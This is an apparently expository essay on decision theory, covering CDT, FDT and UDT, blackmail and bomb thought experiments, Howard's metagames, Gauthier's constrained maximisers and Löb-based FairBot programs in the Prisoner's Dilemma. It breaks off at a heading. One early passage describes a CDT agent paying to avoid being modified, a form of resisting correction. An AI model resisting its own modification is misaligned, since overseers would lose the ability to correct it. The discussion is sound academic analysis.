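Policy-based CDT treats the researcher's prediction as fixed, because no choice the agent makes while it is running can alter the original code or the researcher's copy. Let *p* be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. Refusing has an expected cost of $150 million × *p* and paying has an expected cost of $100 million × *p*, so paying is better for any *p* above zero. The same reasoning leads a CDT player to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Choosing among policies doesn't help, because the agent still assumes that the prediction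 would be the same under each.

A CDT agent may even resist being improved. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the agent is about to face retro blackmail, and is certain that the instance in the researcher's prediction would not modify itself, it would pay $49 million to avoid a modification that made it refuse to pay the blackmailer. That is just under the extra $50 million it would lose by refusing instead of giving in.

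To avoid the blackmail, the agent needs to combine policy selection with logical dependence. The researcher's prediction comes from the same code as the agent's choice, so if that code leads the agent to refuse, the researcher will predict refusal. An agent that takes this into account expects to lose nothing by refusing and $100 million by paying. UDT combines both parts, as does the version of FDT that chooses among policies.

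The order of events matters in the same way when a CDT agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Before the copying, the agent would modify itself to cooperate, because the change would carry over to the copy and raise its payoff from 1 to 2. After the copying, it would make no change and defect. Its preferences are the same at both times, but what it can causally affect has changed. Some causal decision theorists accept this result and hold that it can be rational to bind yourself in advance, and also rational to give in if you have missed the chance.

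### The Bomb

A policy of refusing to pay is attractive as long as the blackmail never happens. Critics of FDT focus on the rare case where the prediction is wrong, the blackmail happens, and the agent still has to refuse.

MacAskill gives an extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but if it contains a bomb, you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She made one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. She left a note telling you that she predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

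You take Right under CDT and EDT but Left under FDT, because if your decision procedure output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty. MacAskill thinks taking Left is more implausible than any choice you would make under EDT or CDT. It conflicts with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what situation you are in and what each action would bring you, you should take the action with the highest payoff. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle could cover near certainty.

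As a policy, taking Left looks much better. If burning to death is as bad as losing *L* dollars, the policy of taking Left costs *L* divided by a trillion trillion on average, while taking Right always costs $100, so Left is the better policy unless *L* is more than $100 trillion trillion. Defenders of FDT compare someone who complains about facing the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. They think a choice should be judged by the probabilities that define the problem, under which an agent that takes Left almost never faces a bomb.

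This comparison is not quite fair to MacAskill, because a gambler who has lost a bet has no decision left to make, while someone looking at the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. The defenders need to explain why that person should act on odds that no longer describe their situation.

The example also depends on what the simulation saw. If the predictor simulated you without a note, you could adopt the policy "take Left, unless a note says there is a bomb in it". The simulation would take Left, so the box would almost always be empty, and if the predictor made a mistake, you would see the note and pay $100 to avoid the bomb. This policy is better than always taking Left, and FDT would recommend it. The conflict arises only if the simulation saw the same note, because then the predictor was predicting your response to the note.

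Schwarz makes the objection with a smaller price in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely well, but not infallibly. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Under FDT you refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you *are* being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed isn't one of your options. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

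One reply, which a commenter pointed out to Schwarz, is that you might be a hypothetical version of yourself whose response determines whether the real you is ever blackmailed. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real one. His answer seems right for someone who has actually received a demand, and it means that FDT's defenders have to justify refusing even when you are sure the demand is real.

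### Judging a branch or judging a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that among people who have already received the blackmail letter, those who follow CDT do far better, and that FDT agents do better only if one also counts the letters they never receive. He agrees that it makes sense to count these when deciding what sort of agent to build. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, though he doesn't claim he can prove this.

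He also argues that FDT agents must consider more than the effects of their own dispositions. Suppose a man is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that a child would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has the child, and his life is much worse than that of a man who follows CDT. Nobody here predicts or rewards anyone, so FDT's defenders can't point to a blackmailer or a predictor who treats FDT agents better.

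MacAskill traces part of the disagreement to an ambiguity about whether FDT is meant to evaluate actions, agents, or decision procedures. He gives the example of rule consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences and an action by whether it follows the best rules, so the right action need not have the best consequences. Similarly, taking Left could be part of the best policy and still be a terrible action when the agent knows Left contains a bomb.

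Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action in advance, it should also be rational to act predictably as if you had. Their favourite example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so agents who follow CDT or EDT can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. Many people think the rational agent pays.

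The same people often give the opposite answer in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure and conclude that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. This weakens the appeal to intuition in the Bomb case. However, the person who takes Left in front of the bomb dies for a policy that has already failed, whereas the hitchhiker pays after the policy has worked and brought a gain worth far more than the $1,000.

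*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise by treating the reason for taking Left as separate from decision theory, something like a duty to cooperate with your past self, who would have wanted you to follow the policy. The recommendations stay the same, but someone who accepts them no longer has to claim that burning to death is the best available action.

Schwarz also suggests that anyone who wants an agent to refuse blackmail could change what the agent cares about. A proud or vengeful agent might prefer ruin to giving in, and under CDT it should then refuse. The same approach works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row cares about Column's payoff as much as its own, cooperating is worth 4 to Row when Column cooperates and 3 when Column defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2 in the same two cases. Cooperating is then better for Row whatever Column does.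 But this changes the payoffs in the table, so it leaves open what players with the original payoffs should do.

### How early should the agent choose?

An updateless agent chooses its policy from the standpoint it had before its observations. That standpoint is easy to identify when the agent observes a coloured lamp or a blackmail letter. It is harder to identify when the "observation" is the result of the agent's own reasoning, such as the answer to a long calculation, because the agent has to reason to compare policies at all, and it learns something at each step.

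Abram Demski, who has worked on these theories at MIRI, has proposed that an agent should reason for a limited time, choose a policy for responding to whatever it works out later, then keep reasoning and apply the policy. This raises the question of how long the first stage should last. An agent that stops too early knows too little to choose well, while one that stops too late has already learned facts that its policy was meant to cover.

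For example, suppose Column quickly and accurately predicts Row's move, then plays the same move. Row has much more computing power and can eventually calculate what Column will do. If Row waits for that result and treats Column's move as fixed, defecting earns Row 1 more either way, so Row defects. Column foresees this and defects too, so each gets 1.

If Row chooses its policy after learning how Column decides, but before calculating Column's move, it can compare "cooperate whatever the calculation shows", which is worth 2, with "defect whatever the calculation shows", which is worth 1. It cooperates, and so does Column. But if Row chooses earlier still, before learning that Column forecasts its move, it has no reason to think the two moves are connected, so it chooses to defect and each player gets 1 again.

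So Row does well only if it chooses within a certain interval, and it may not be able to tell when that interval begins or ends without doing the reasoning it is supposed to postpone. Demski's proposal leaves the stopping time open. If a second player also gains by choosing early, the two could end up racing to commit first.

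## Answering the other player's move

In the last example, Column forecasts Row's move and then plays the same one. We can call this response rule "match", and the other three "always C", "always D" and "opposite". The players' moves are clear in that example because Row just picks a move and only Column responds. When both players respond, their moves are no longer obvious.

### Sixteen pairs of rules

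The outcome of a pair of rules is a pair of moves that obeys both. If Row matches and Column always defects, for example, Column plays D and Row copies it. The table gives the outcome of every pair of rules, with Row's move first.

| | Column: always C | Column: always D | Column: match | Column: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row: always C | CC | CD | CC | CD |
| Row: always D | DC | DD | DD | DC |
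| Row: match | CC | DD | CC or DD | none |
| Row: opposite | DC | CD | none | CD or DC |

Twelve pairs have exactly one outcome, and in each of these at least one player ignores the other's move. If both players match, CC and DD both fit the rules, and the rules don't determine which occurs, even though CC is worth 2 to each player and DD only 1. If both play opposite, CD and DC both fit, and the players would prefer different ones.

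If Row's policy is to match Column's move and Column's policy is to play the opposite of Row's, no pair of moves satisfies both policies. If Row plays C, Column must play D. Row must then play D as well, so Column must play C, which brings Row back to C. The same happens with the roles reversed.

So a pair of response rules may not determine what happens. This makes it awkward to have the players choose rules instead of actions, because a game must have a payoff for every combination of choices, and four of these sixteen combinations don't determine one.

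We could fill part of the gap by stipulating that two matchers cooperate, but their cooperation would then come entirely from the stipulation, and it would be equally justified to stipulate that they defect. If they are stipulated to cooperate, neither can gain by switching to always D, which would cut its payoff from 2 to 1, or to always C, which would leave it at 2.

The problem also arises for computer programs. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (J. V. Howard, 1988) uses the same payoffs as here and gives each program its opponent's code before it moves. A program could simulate its opponent to predict its move. But if the opponent does the same, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a move. A time limit stops the computation, but the programmer has to decide what the program plays when time runs out.

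### Letting only one player respond

One way to avoid the gaps is to let Row pick an action and Column pick a rule. Every combination then has one outcome, and Column is in the same position as a player who moves after seeing Row's move.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this version of the dilemma to David Hume, who described two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. But the farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, and he expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is in. So he doesn't help, and both lose their harvests for lack of trust.

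The same thing happens with the four rules. If Column were certain to match, Row would cooperate. But if Row cooperates, Column gets 3 from always D and only 2 from match. If Row defects, no rule gives Column more than always D does. In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays D and Column plays always D, and each gets 1. Column would like Row to believe that Column will match, but has no reason to do so.

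### Howard's metagame

The game theorist Nigel Howard (not the J. V. Howard above) found a way to give Column a reason. In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), he lets Row respond too, but to Column's rule rather than Column's move. Column picks one of the four rules. Row picks a policy that assigns C or D to each rule, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 policies. Column's rule and Row's policy together determine Row's move, and Column's rule then determines Column's move from Row's. This isn't circular, so each of the 64 combinations has exactly one outcome.

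Howard called this a metagame. The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, sets out the full table and marks three equilibria. To derive them, start with Row's best reply to each rule:

- Against always C, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.
- Against always D, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
- Against match, Row gets 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.
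- Against opposite, Row gets 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

Row therefore wants to cooperate with a matcher and defect otherwise. In an equilibrium, Row's policy must contain the best reply to the rule Column is using. Its replies to the other three rules don't affect Row's payoff, but they determine whether Column would gain by switching rules.

Column can't be using "always C" or "opposite" in an equilibrium. Row would defect against either policy, leaving Column with 0, and Column could get at least 1 by switching to "always D".

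Suppose Column uses always D. Row defects and both get 1. If Row cooperated against any of the other rules, Column would switch to it, getting 2 from always C or match, or 3 from opposite. So this is an equilibrium only if Row's policy is to defect against all four rules.

Now suppose Column uses match. Row cooperates and both get 2. Column would switch to always D or opposite if Row cooperated against either one, because that would give Column 3. Row's policy must therefore be to defect against both. Column can never get more than 2 from always C, so Row can reply to it with either C or D, which gives two more equilibria.

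The next table shows the payoffs under the three policies, with Row's payoff first.

| Column's rule | Row defects against every rule | Row cooperates only with match | Row cooperates with match and always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Always D | 1, 1 (equilibrium) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Match | 1, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |
| Opposite | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

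In the two cooperative equilibria, each player's conditional choice keeps the other from defecting. If Column switches from match to always D, Row responds with D and Column's payoff drops from 2 to 1. If Column switches to opposite, Row defects, Column responds with C, and Column gets 0. If Row switches to a policy that defects against match, Column defects too and Row's payoff drops from 2 to 1.

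The equilibrium that ends in DD deters cooperation in much the same way. Row would get 0 by cooperating, because Column plays always D. Column would get 0 by switching to always C or opposite and would gain nothing by switching to match, because Row would still defect.

Taylor accepts that players actually in this metagame wouldn't expect to end up at DD, since both prefer the other equilibria. He would expect Row to choose the policy of cooperating only if Column uses match, because it does better than its cooperative rival if Column uses always C. No other policy does better against any of Column's four rules. Swapping the players' roles gives the same result, and Howard proved that adding further levels of response produces no new equilibrium outcomes. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport was so impressed that he declared the paradox of the Prisoner's Dilemma resolved.

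### Is it still the same game?

Taylor disagrees because the players in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma choose without knowing each other's choice. However long Row thinks about policies and rules, Row must finally play C or D, and Column's move can't depend on which one Row plays. The metagame requires that dependence. A referee could create it by collecting a policy from one player and a rule from the other and working out the moves, but then one player would in effect be moving after the other.

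The players might instead announce their intentions. Taylor replies that announcements achieve nothing unless they are binding, and that players who could make binding agreements would agree to cooperate and not need metagames. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, also denies that metagame theory solves the paradox.

Taylor also complains that Howard keeps changing his account of what a metagame represents. In some passages the players bargain, and in others one player chooses with full knowledge of what the other has chosen. Elsewhere they only act as if they were choosing in sequence, with each correctly predicting the other. These are quite different situations, and in the first two the players are no longer playing the original game.

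The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even players who could read each other's intentions would have to decide who matches and who responds to the matching. If both match, the outcome can be either CC or DD, as the first table shows. If both adopt policies for responding to rules, neither has a rule for the other to respond to.

Unequal computing power could determine which player answers the other's move. J. V. Howard imagines a fast program that always has time to work out what a slow one will do, and then plays the same move. He calls this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT. The slow program effectively faces Newcomb's problem, with the fast program as the predictor, and its best move is to cooperate. Its programmer can store a copy of the fast program's code, so that the slow program cooperates when it meets that code and defects against any other program. This is close to the policy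 of cooperating only with a match.

If several programmers do this, and each slow program also cooperates with exact copies of itself, the fast programs score best because every program cooperates with them, while slow programs by different programmers defect against each other. But no program can be the fastest of all. A program could simulate any opponent for a set number of steps, then copy the opponent's move if the simulation finishes in time and defect if it doesn't. A program with a higher limit could still predict it.

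According to Taylor, Nigel Howard claims in *Paradoxes of Rationality* that the theory describes how real people reason. His later paper *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976) calls the solution "descriptive, not normative". This is a fair reply to the charge that metagames are bad advice, but it doesn't address what Row should do. It also doesn't answer Taylor's objection, because people who reason this way about a one-shot game would still be wrong to suppose that the other player's move responds to theirs.

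Ille (2013) offers a stronger defence in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, while reviewing a method that Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel built on Howard's work. Critics speak of a "metagame fallacy" because a player convinced that the other will cooperate can still gain by defecting, so higher-order reasoning just recreates the original dilemma. Ille replies that this objection overlooks the players' ability to predict each other. If each believes that the other anticipates their choice, the two choices are correlated, and a player who considers defecting should expect to meet defection more often.

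He gives a formula for how strong the correlation must be. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 3/4, the same as for a near copy, so the defence works under EDT but not under CDT. The argument no longer uses the sixteen policies and relies only on the belief that each player can predict the other.

Ille admits that this assumes a lot. Both players must think themselves predictable, believe that the other thinks so too, and so on without end. He adds that truly one-shot games are unrealistic, and that people may rely on the habits they use with someone they expect to meet again.

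### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compares two dispositions rather than dividing the players into levels. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for him given what he expects others to do, so he defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to do likewise and defects against everyone else. He would cooperate even in the last round of a repeated game if he expected the other player to share his disposition, so he is not just returning favours in the hope of more.

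Parfit (2001) explains that the argument begins with promises. People often make agreements in which each person gives up something to bring the others a larger benefit. All gain if everyone keeps the agreement, but each would often gain more by breaking it. Gauthier predicts that purely self-interested people would intend to break such promises. If others can tell, they will leave these people out of their agreements, and the self-interested will do worse than trustworthy people.

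Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes two opposing arguments from Gauthier about players whose dispositions everyone can see. One favours straightforward maximisation. If the other player will cooperate with probability *x*, a straightforward maximiser defects and gets 3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*. A constrained maximiser who correctly predicts the other's move cooperates only when the other does, and gets 2*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + *x*. The straightforward maximiser therefore does better for any *x* above zero.

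Gauthier rejects this argument because it keeps *x* the same for both dispositions. A constrained maximiser who recognises another will cooperate and get 2, while a straightforward maximiser who meets that person will get only 1. Even a follower of CDT can agree, since a disposition that others can see affects how they behave.

People can't see one another's dispositions this clearly, so Gauthier needs a version of the argument that allows for mistakes. Three quantities matter:

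- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into cooperating.

In all other encounters, both players defect and get 1. A constrained maximiser gains 1 more than this by cooperating with another of his kind and loses 1 when someone fools him, so his average payoff is 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 more whenever he fools someone, for an average of 1 + 2*rq*. The constrained maximiser therefore does better when

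*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if they recognise each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat. If a tenth are, it must be more than eleven times as often. If the chance of recognising each other (*p*) is 0.8 and the chance of falling for a cheat (*q*) is 0.2, then in an evenly split population constrained maximisers get an average payoff of 1.3 and straightforward maximisers get 1.2. If only a fifth are constrained maximisers, they average 1 and straightforward maximisers average 1.08. Constrained maximisers then do no better than if everyone defected.

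The argument therefore explains much better why people should keep this disposition where it is common than why anyone should be among the first to adopt it. People's behaviour can also change *p* and *q*. Straightforward maximisers have strong reason to learn to look trustworthy, which raises *q*, and the others have reason to become better judges of character.

Gauthier also has to show that acting on the disposition is rational, because Row would still do better by defecting once Row has convinced Column to cooperate. He holds that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics ask what such a disposition could be. If it is a mechanism that Row can't switch off, it explains why Row cooperates but doesn't make cooperating rational. If it is a change in Row's preferences, cooperating is what Row now most wants to do, and the payoff table no longer describes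 those preferences.

### Two dispositions that define each other

Suppose both players are constrained maximisers. Each will cooperate if they expect the other to cooperate, but it is unclear where either player's expectation should come from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Gauthier's idea as a rule to cooperate with a player who would cooperate if you did, and otherwise to defect. Only players using always C or match would cooperate if you did, so Gauthier's rule is the metagame policy that cooperates with those two and defects against always D and opposite. This policy appears in one of the two cooperative equilibria.

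But in that equilibrium Column is a matcher, not another constrained maximiser. If Column also follows Gauthier's rule, Row has to ask whether Column would cooperate if Row did, and Column has to ask the same about Row. If both answer yes, both cooperate. If both answer no, each defects whatever the other does. The answers are correct in either case, so the rule doesn't determine which outcome occurs, just as matching doesn't when both players match. Two people who follow Gauthier's rule perfectly could therefore always defect against each other.

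One answer is that Row's expectation can come from ordinary evidence, such as Column's reputation or past conduct, so Row doesn't need to trace Column's reasoning about Row's reasoning. This is probably how people manage in practice, and it fits Gauthier's appeal to how well we read one another. But it doesn't rule out mutual defection. If everyone expects defection, constrained maximisers defect, which gives everyone more evidence for that expectation.

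J. V. Howard shows that a computer program can avoid the question by checking whether its opponent has exactly the same code. But such a program won't cooperate with one that differs only by a few extra spaces, so it cooperates with far fewer players than Gauthier had in mind. Another approach, which needs some mathematical logic, has each program look for a proof that the other will cooperate.

### Danielson's programs

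In *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson sides with Gauthier but wants to test moral principles empirically. His players are programs that can read and run each other's code. He wrote an approximation of a constrained maximiser that cooperates with a copy of itself, which is enough to answer the charge that the idea is incoherent. But it doesn't show that Gauthier's definition requires cooperation. The program cooperates with its copy because of how Danielson wrote it, and another programmer could write one that fits the same definition but defects.

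Treating the players as programs also makes a response rule binding. A person can drop a conditional intention when doing so would benefit them, but a program has to follow its code. The question then becomes what kind of player to build, which Schwarz and other critics of FDT readily distinguish from how a player should choose.

Danielson prefers a rule called reciprocal cooperation to Gauthier's. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with a player who would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. This is the metagame policy that cooperates only with match. Taken literally, the rule has the same problem as Gauthier's when it meets itself, but Danielson wrote an approximation that also cooperates with itself. The table shows what each player on the left gets against each player along the top.

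| | Always C | Always D | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximiser | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two programs differ only in how they respond to a player who always cooperates. The constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 2, while the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 3.

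This difference can affect a whole population. If everyone is either a constrained maximiser or an unconditional cooperator, they all get 2, so nothing stops unconditional cooperators from becoming more common. If they make up more than half the population, a newcomer who always defects will average more than 2 and do better than anyone else. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by exploiting unconditional cooperators. In any mixture of reciprocal and unconditional cooperators, the reciprocal cooperators average at least as much as a defector would.

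Reciprocal cooperation is an unattractive way to protect cooperation. In *Artificial Morality*, the chapter after the one on reciprocal cooperation is titled "A Moral Monster?". Philipps (1994) also studies conditional and reciprocal cooperators in computer simulations, and suggests in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that the Prisoner's Dilemma can represent contracts. On that reading, a reciprocal cooperator keeps its contracts with people who would retaliate and breaks them with people who would keep their side regardless.

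Neither program can play against every opponent, because some pairings send both players into endless loops. Whether this happens depends on the details of the code. There is also no definite standard of success. In Nigel Howard's metagame, Row can compare one policy with the fifteen others, but a program might meet any other program, and its score depends on which ones it meets.

Evolution removes players who do badly against the opponents they meet, but that may not be enough to choose between the rules. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, notes that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies pass the evolutionary test proposed by Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan.

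## A program that tests every rule against its opponent

Danielson built each of his programs around a rule he had already chosen. In 2012 orthonormal, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tried to design a program that would find the best rule for itself against each opponent it met. The series *Decision Theories* describes the setting, an imaginary tournament. Each contestant submits one program, and the programs play one-shot games in pairs, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before moving, each program can read the payoff table and the other program's source code. The programs have no memory of earlier rounds and can't rewrite themselves. The opponents may include very simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, and copies of the contestant's own program.

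In the Prisoner's Dilemma, orthonormal wanted a program that defects against players that always cooperate and players that always defect, cooperates with a matcher and with itself, and never cooperates with a player that defects. It also had to work without checking whether the opponent's code was the same as its own, because two programs can behave identically without either being able to prove it.

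### Supposing your own move

The obvious method is for the program to suppose that it plays C, deduce its payoff, do the same for D, and play the move with the higher payoff. But the program will play only one of these moves, so one of the suppositions is false, and in standard logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false.

For example, suppose a program gets $1 for output *a* and $10 for output *b*. If it first proves that it outputs *a*, it can also prove "if I output *b*, I get $0". It compares $1 with $0 and outputs *a*. Everything it has proved is true, but it has missed out on $9. The series calls these misleading conditionals spurious counterfactuals. Vladimir Slepnev, who worked on the same problems, proved that a logically valid deduction routine can make this mistake. Another LessWrong user, gRR, proved that malicious code in the game can trick a program even if its deduction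 routine is good.

The program works out what the opponent would do against other, simpler programs. It avoids the problem because it supposes nothing about its own move.

### Testing constant actions

The first version tests two programs, always C and always D. It deduces how the opponent would play against each, calculates what each would earn, and copies the one that earns more. This works in Newcomb's problem. The predictor would fill the opaque box for a program that always takes only that box and leave it empty for one that always takes both, so taking only the opaque box earns more.

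The first version of the program fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Suppose Row and Column both run it, and Row calculates how Column would respond to always C. Column would earn 2 from C and 3 from D, so Column would defect. Against always D, Column would earn 0 from C and 1 from D, so it would defect again. Row therefore calculates that always C would earn 0 and always D would earn 1, and defects. Column does the same, and each gets 1.

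The tests lead to this result because Column's move can't change what a constant program does, and Column therefore always earns more by defecting against it.

The first version also assumes that the opponent will treat it the same way as the simple program it copies, which may be false. A predictor might be able to predict the two constant programs but not the more complicated program testing them, which would then take only the opaque box and find it empty. To prevent this, orthonormal required Row to prove, before copying a test program, that Column's move against Row itself would give Row at least as much as the test program would get. This protects Row from opponents that would treat it worse than the test program, but two copies of the first version still defect against each other.

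### Testing response rules

The second version tests all four response rules. Each rule becomes a small program that tries to deduce the opponent's move and then plays the reply the rule prescribes. Row then goes through these steps:

1. For each rule, Row works out what Column would do against a program that follows it, and what that program would earn.
2. Row picks the rule that earns the most.
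3. Row searches for a proof that Column would make the same move against Row as against the program that follows this rule.
4. If Row finds the proof, it plays the move that the rule would make. If not, it plays D.

Suppose Column also runs the second version. Column's best replies to the four rules are the same as in Nigel Howard's metagame, so Row's tests should give the following results.

| Rule that Row tests | Column's move | Move the rule makes | Payoff to the rule |
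|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | D | C | 0 |
| Always D | D | D | 1 |
| Match | C | C | 2 |
| Opposite | D | C | 0 |

Match earns the most because it is the only rule under which Column does better by cooperating. Orthonormal compares each rule to a deal that Row might offer. Column accepts the deal if it passes the check in step 3, although neither program sends the other a message.

So far Row has shown only that Column would cooperate with a matcher, and Row is not a simple matcher. In *Decision Theories, Part 3.5*, orthonormal uses the name TrustingBot for a program that skips the check. TrustingBot cooperates whenever match earns the most in its tests, which happens against an opponent running the second version. That opponent would detect that it can defect without affecting what TrustingBot does, so it would get 3 and leave TrustingBot with 0.

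Row must therefore prove that Column cooperates with Row. But Column will cooperate only if it can prove that Row cooperates with Column. If the programs simulated each other instead, neither would ever finish. A search for proofs can succeed because of a theorem in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can represent statements and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what PA itself can prove. Löb showed that, for any statement *S*, whenever PA can prove the claim "if PA proves *S*, then *S* is true", PA can also prove *S* itself.

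In symbols, □*S* means "PA has a proof of *S*", and ⊢ *S* means that PA does prove *S*. The theorem is:

If ⊢ □*S* → *S*, then ⊢ *S*.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that PA proves is equivalent to "if PA proves *L*, then *S*", or □*L* → *S*. A standard technique for constructing self-referential sentences guarantees that such an *L* exists.

1. Suppose PA proves *L*. Then it proves □*L* → *S*. It also proves □*L*, because PA can confirm that a given proof is correct. So it proves *S*. PA can carry out this argument itself, which gives ⊢ □*L* → □*S*.
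2. The theorem assumes that ⊢ □*S* → *S*. Combining this with step 1 gives ⊢ □*L* → *S*.
3. The statement □*L* → *S* is equivalent to *L*, so ⊢ *L*.
4. Since PA proves *L*, it also proves □*L*. With step 2, this gives ⊢ *S*.

### Two FairBots

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the theorem to a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

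When two FairBots meet, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with their code. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. The argument goes like this:

1. ⊢ □*A* → *B* and ⊢ □*B* → *A*, because each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
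2. ⊢ (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), by combining the two parts of step 1. The symbol ∧ means "and".
3. ⊢ □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. ⊢ □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), from steps 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ *A* ∧ *B*, by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both FairBots cooperate, each finds the proof, and each gets 2. The argument doesn't depend on their code being the same. FairBot therefore cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, unlike J. V. Howard's program, which a few extra spaces can stop from cooperating. FairBot can also cooperate with a FairBot that uses different axioms, including some that contradict its own, as long as the two share axioms strong enough for the argument.

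According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), most computer science graduate students wrongly guess that the program will defect against itself, even after a few minutes of discussion. They usually expect the circular search to fail.

The same paper describes FairBot's mirror image, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Löb's theorem implies that two of these programs defect against each other. FairBot and its mirror image both match any move they can predict, so the theorem doesn't show that matching alone leads to cooperation. The outcome depends on whether the programmer made cooperation or defection the move that requires a proof.

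A good reason to prefer FairBot's design is that it outscores its mirror image when both have the same limit on the length of proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping C and D throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 3, while its mirror image cooperates and gets 0.

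### What went wrong with the first proof

Orthonormal originally argued that two programs running the second version would cooperate in the same way as two FairBots, but *Part 3.5* withdraws that argument. It also names the program Masquerade, because the program tries on simpler programs like masks.

The trouble already appears when Masquerade plays FairBot. To cooperate, FairBot must prove that Masquerade will choose a mask that cooperates with FairBot. It must therefore rule out that some other mask gets 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperates. We can see that no mask does, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector if its axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms can prove anything, including that a defector cooperates. Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so FairBot can't complete the proof.

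FairBot could complete the proof if it used stronger axioms than Masquerade does. But this doesn't help when Masquerade plays a copy of itself, since neither copy can have stronger axioms than the other.

The rule "opposite" causes another problem. No pair of moves satisfies both "match" and "opposite", but programs based on these rules still have to play something. AntiFairBot, the program based on "opposite", defects if it proves that the other player cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays FairBot, neither program should find the proof it seeks, so FairBot defects and AntiFairBot cooperates. To prove this, Masquerade would have to show that both searches fail, which requires stronger axioms than either program uses. If Masquerade used those axioms, FairBot would be unable to predict which mask it chooses.

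Leaving out AntiFairBot isn't enough, because FairBot can't even prove from its own axioms that it defects against a program that always defects. It can prove that the other program defects, but it can't rule out that the same axioms also yield a proof that the other program cooperates.

### The repair

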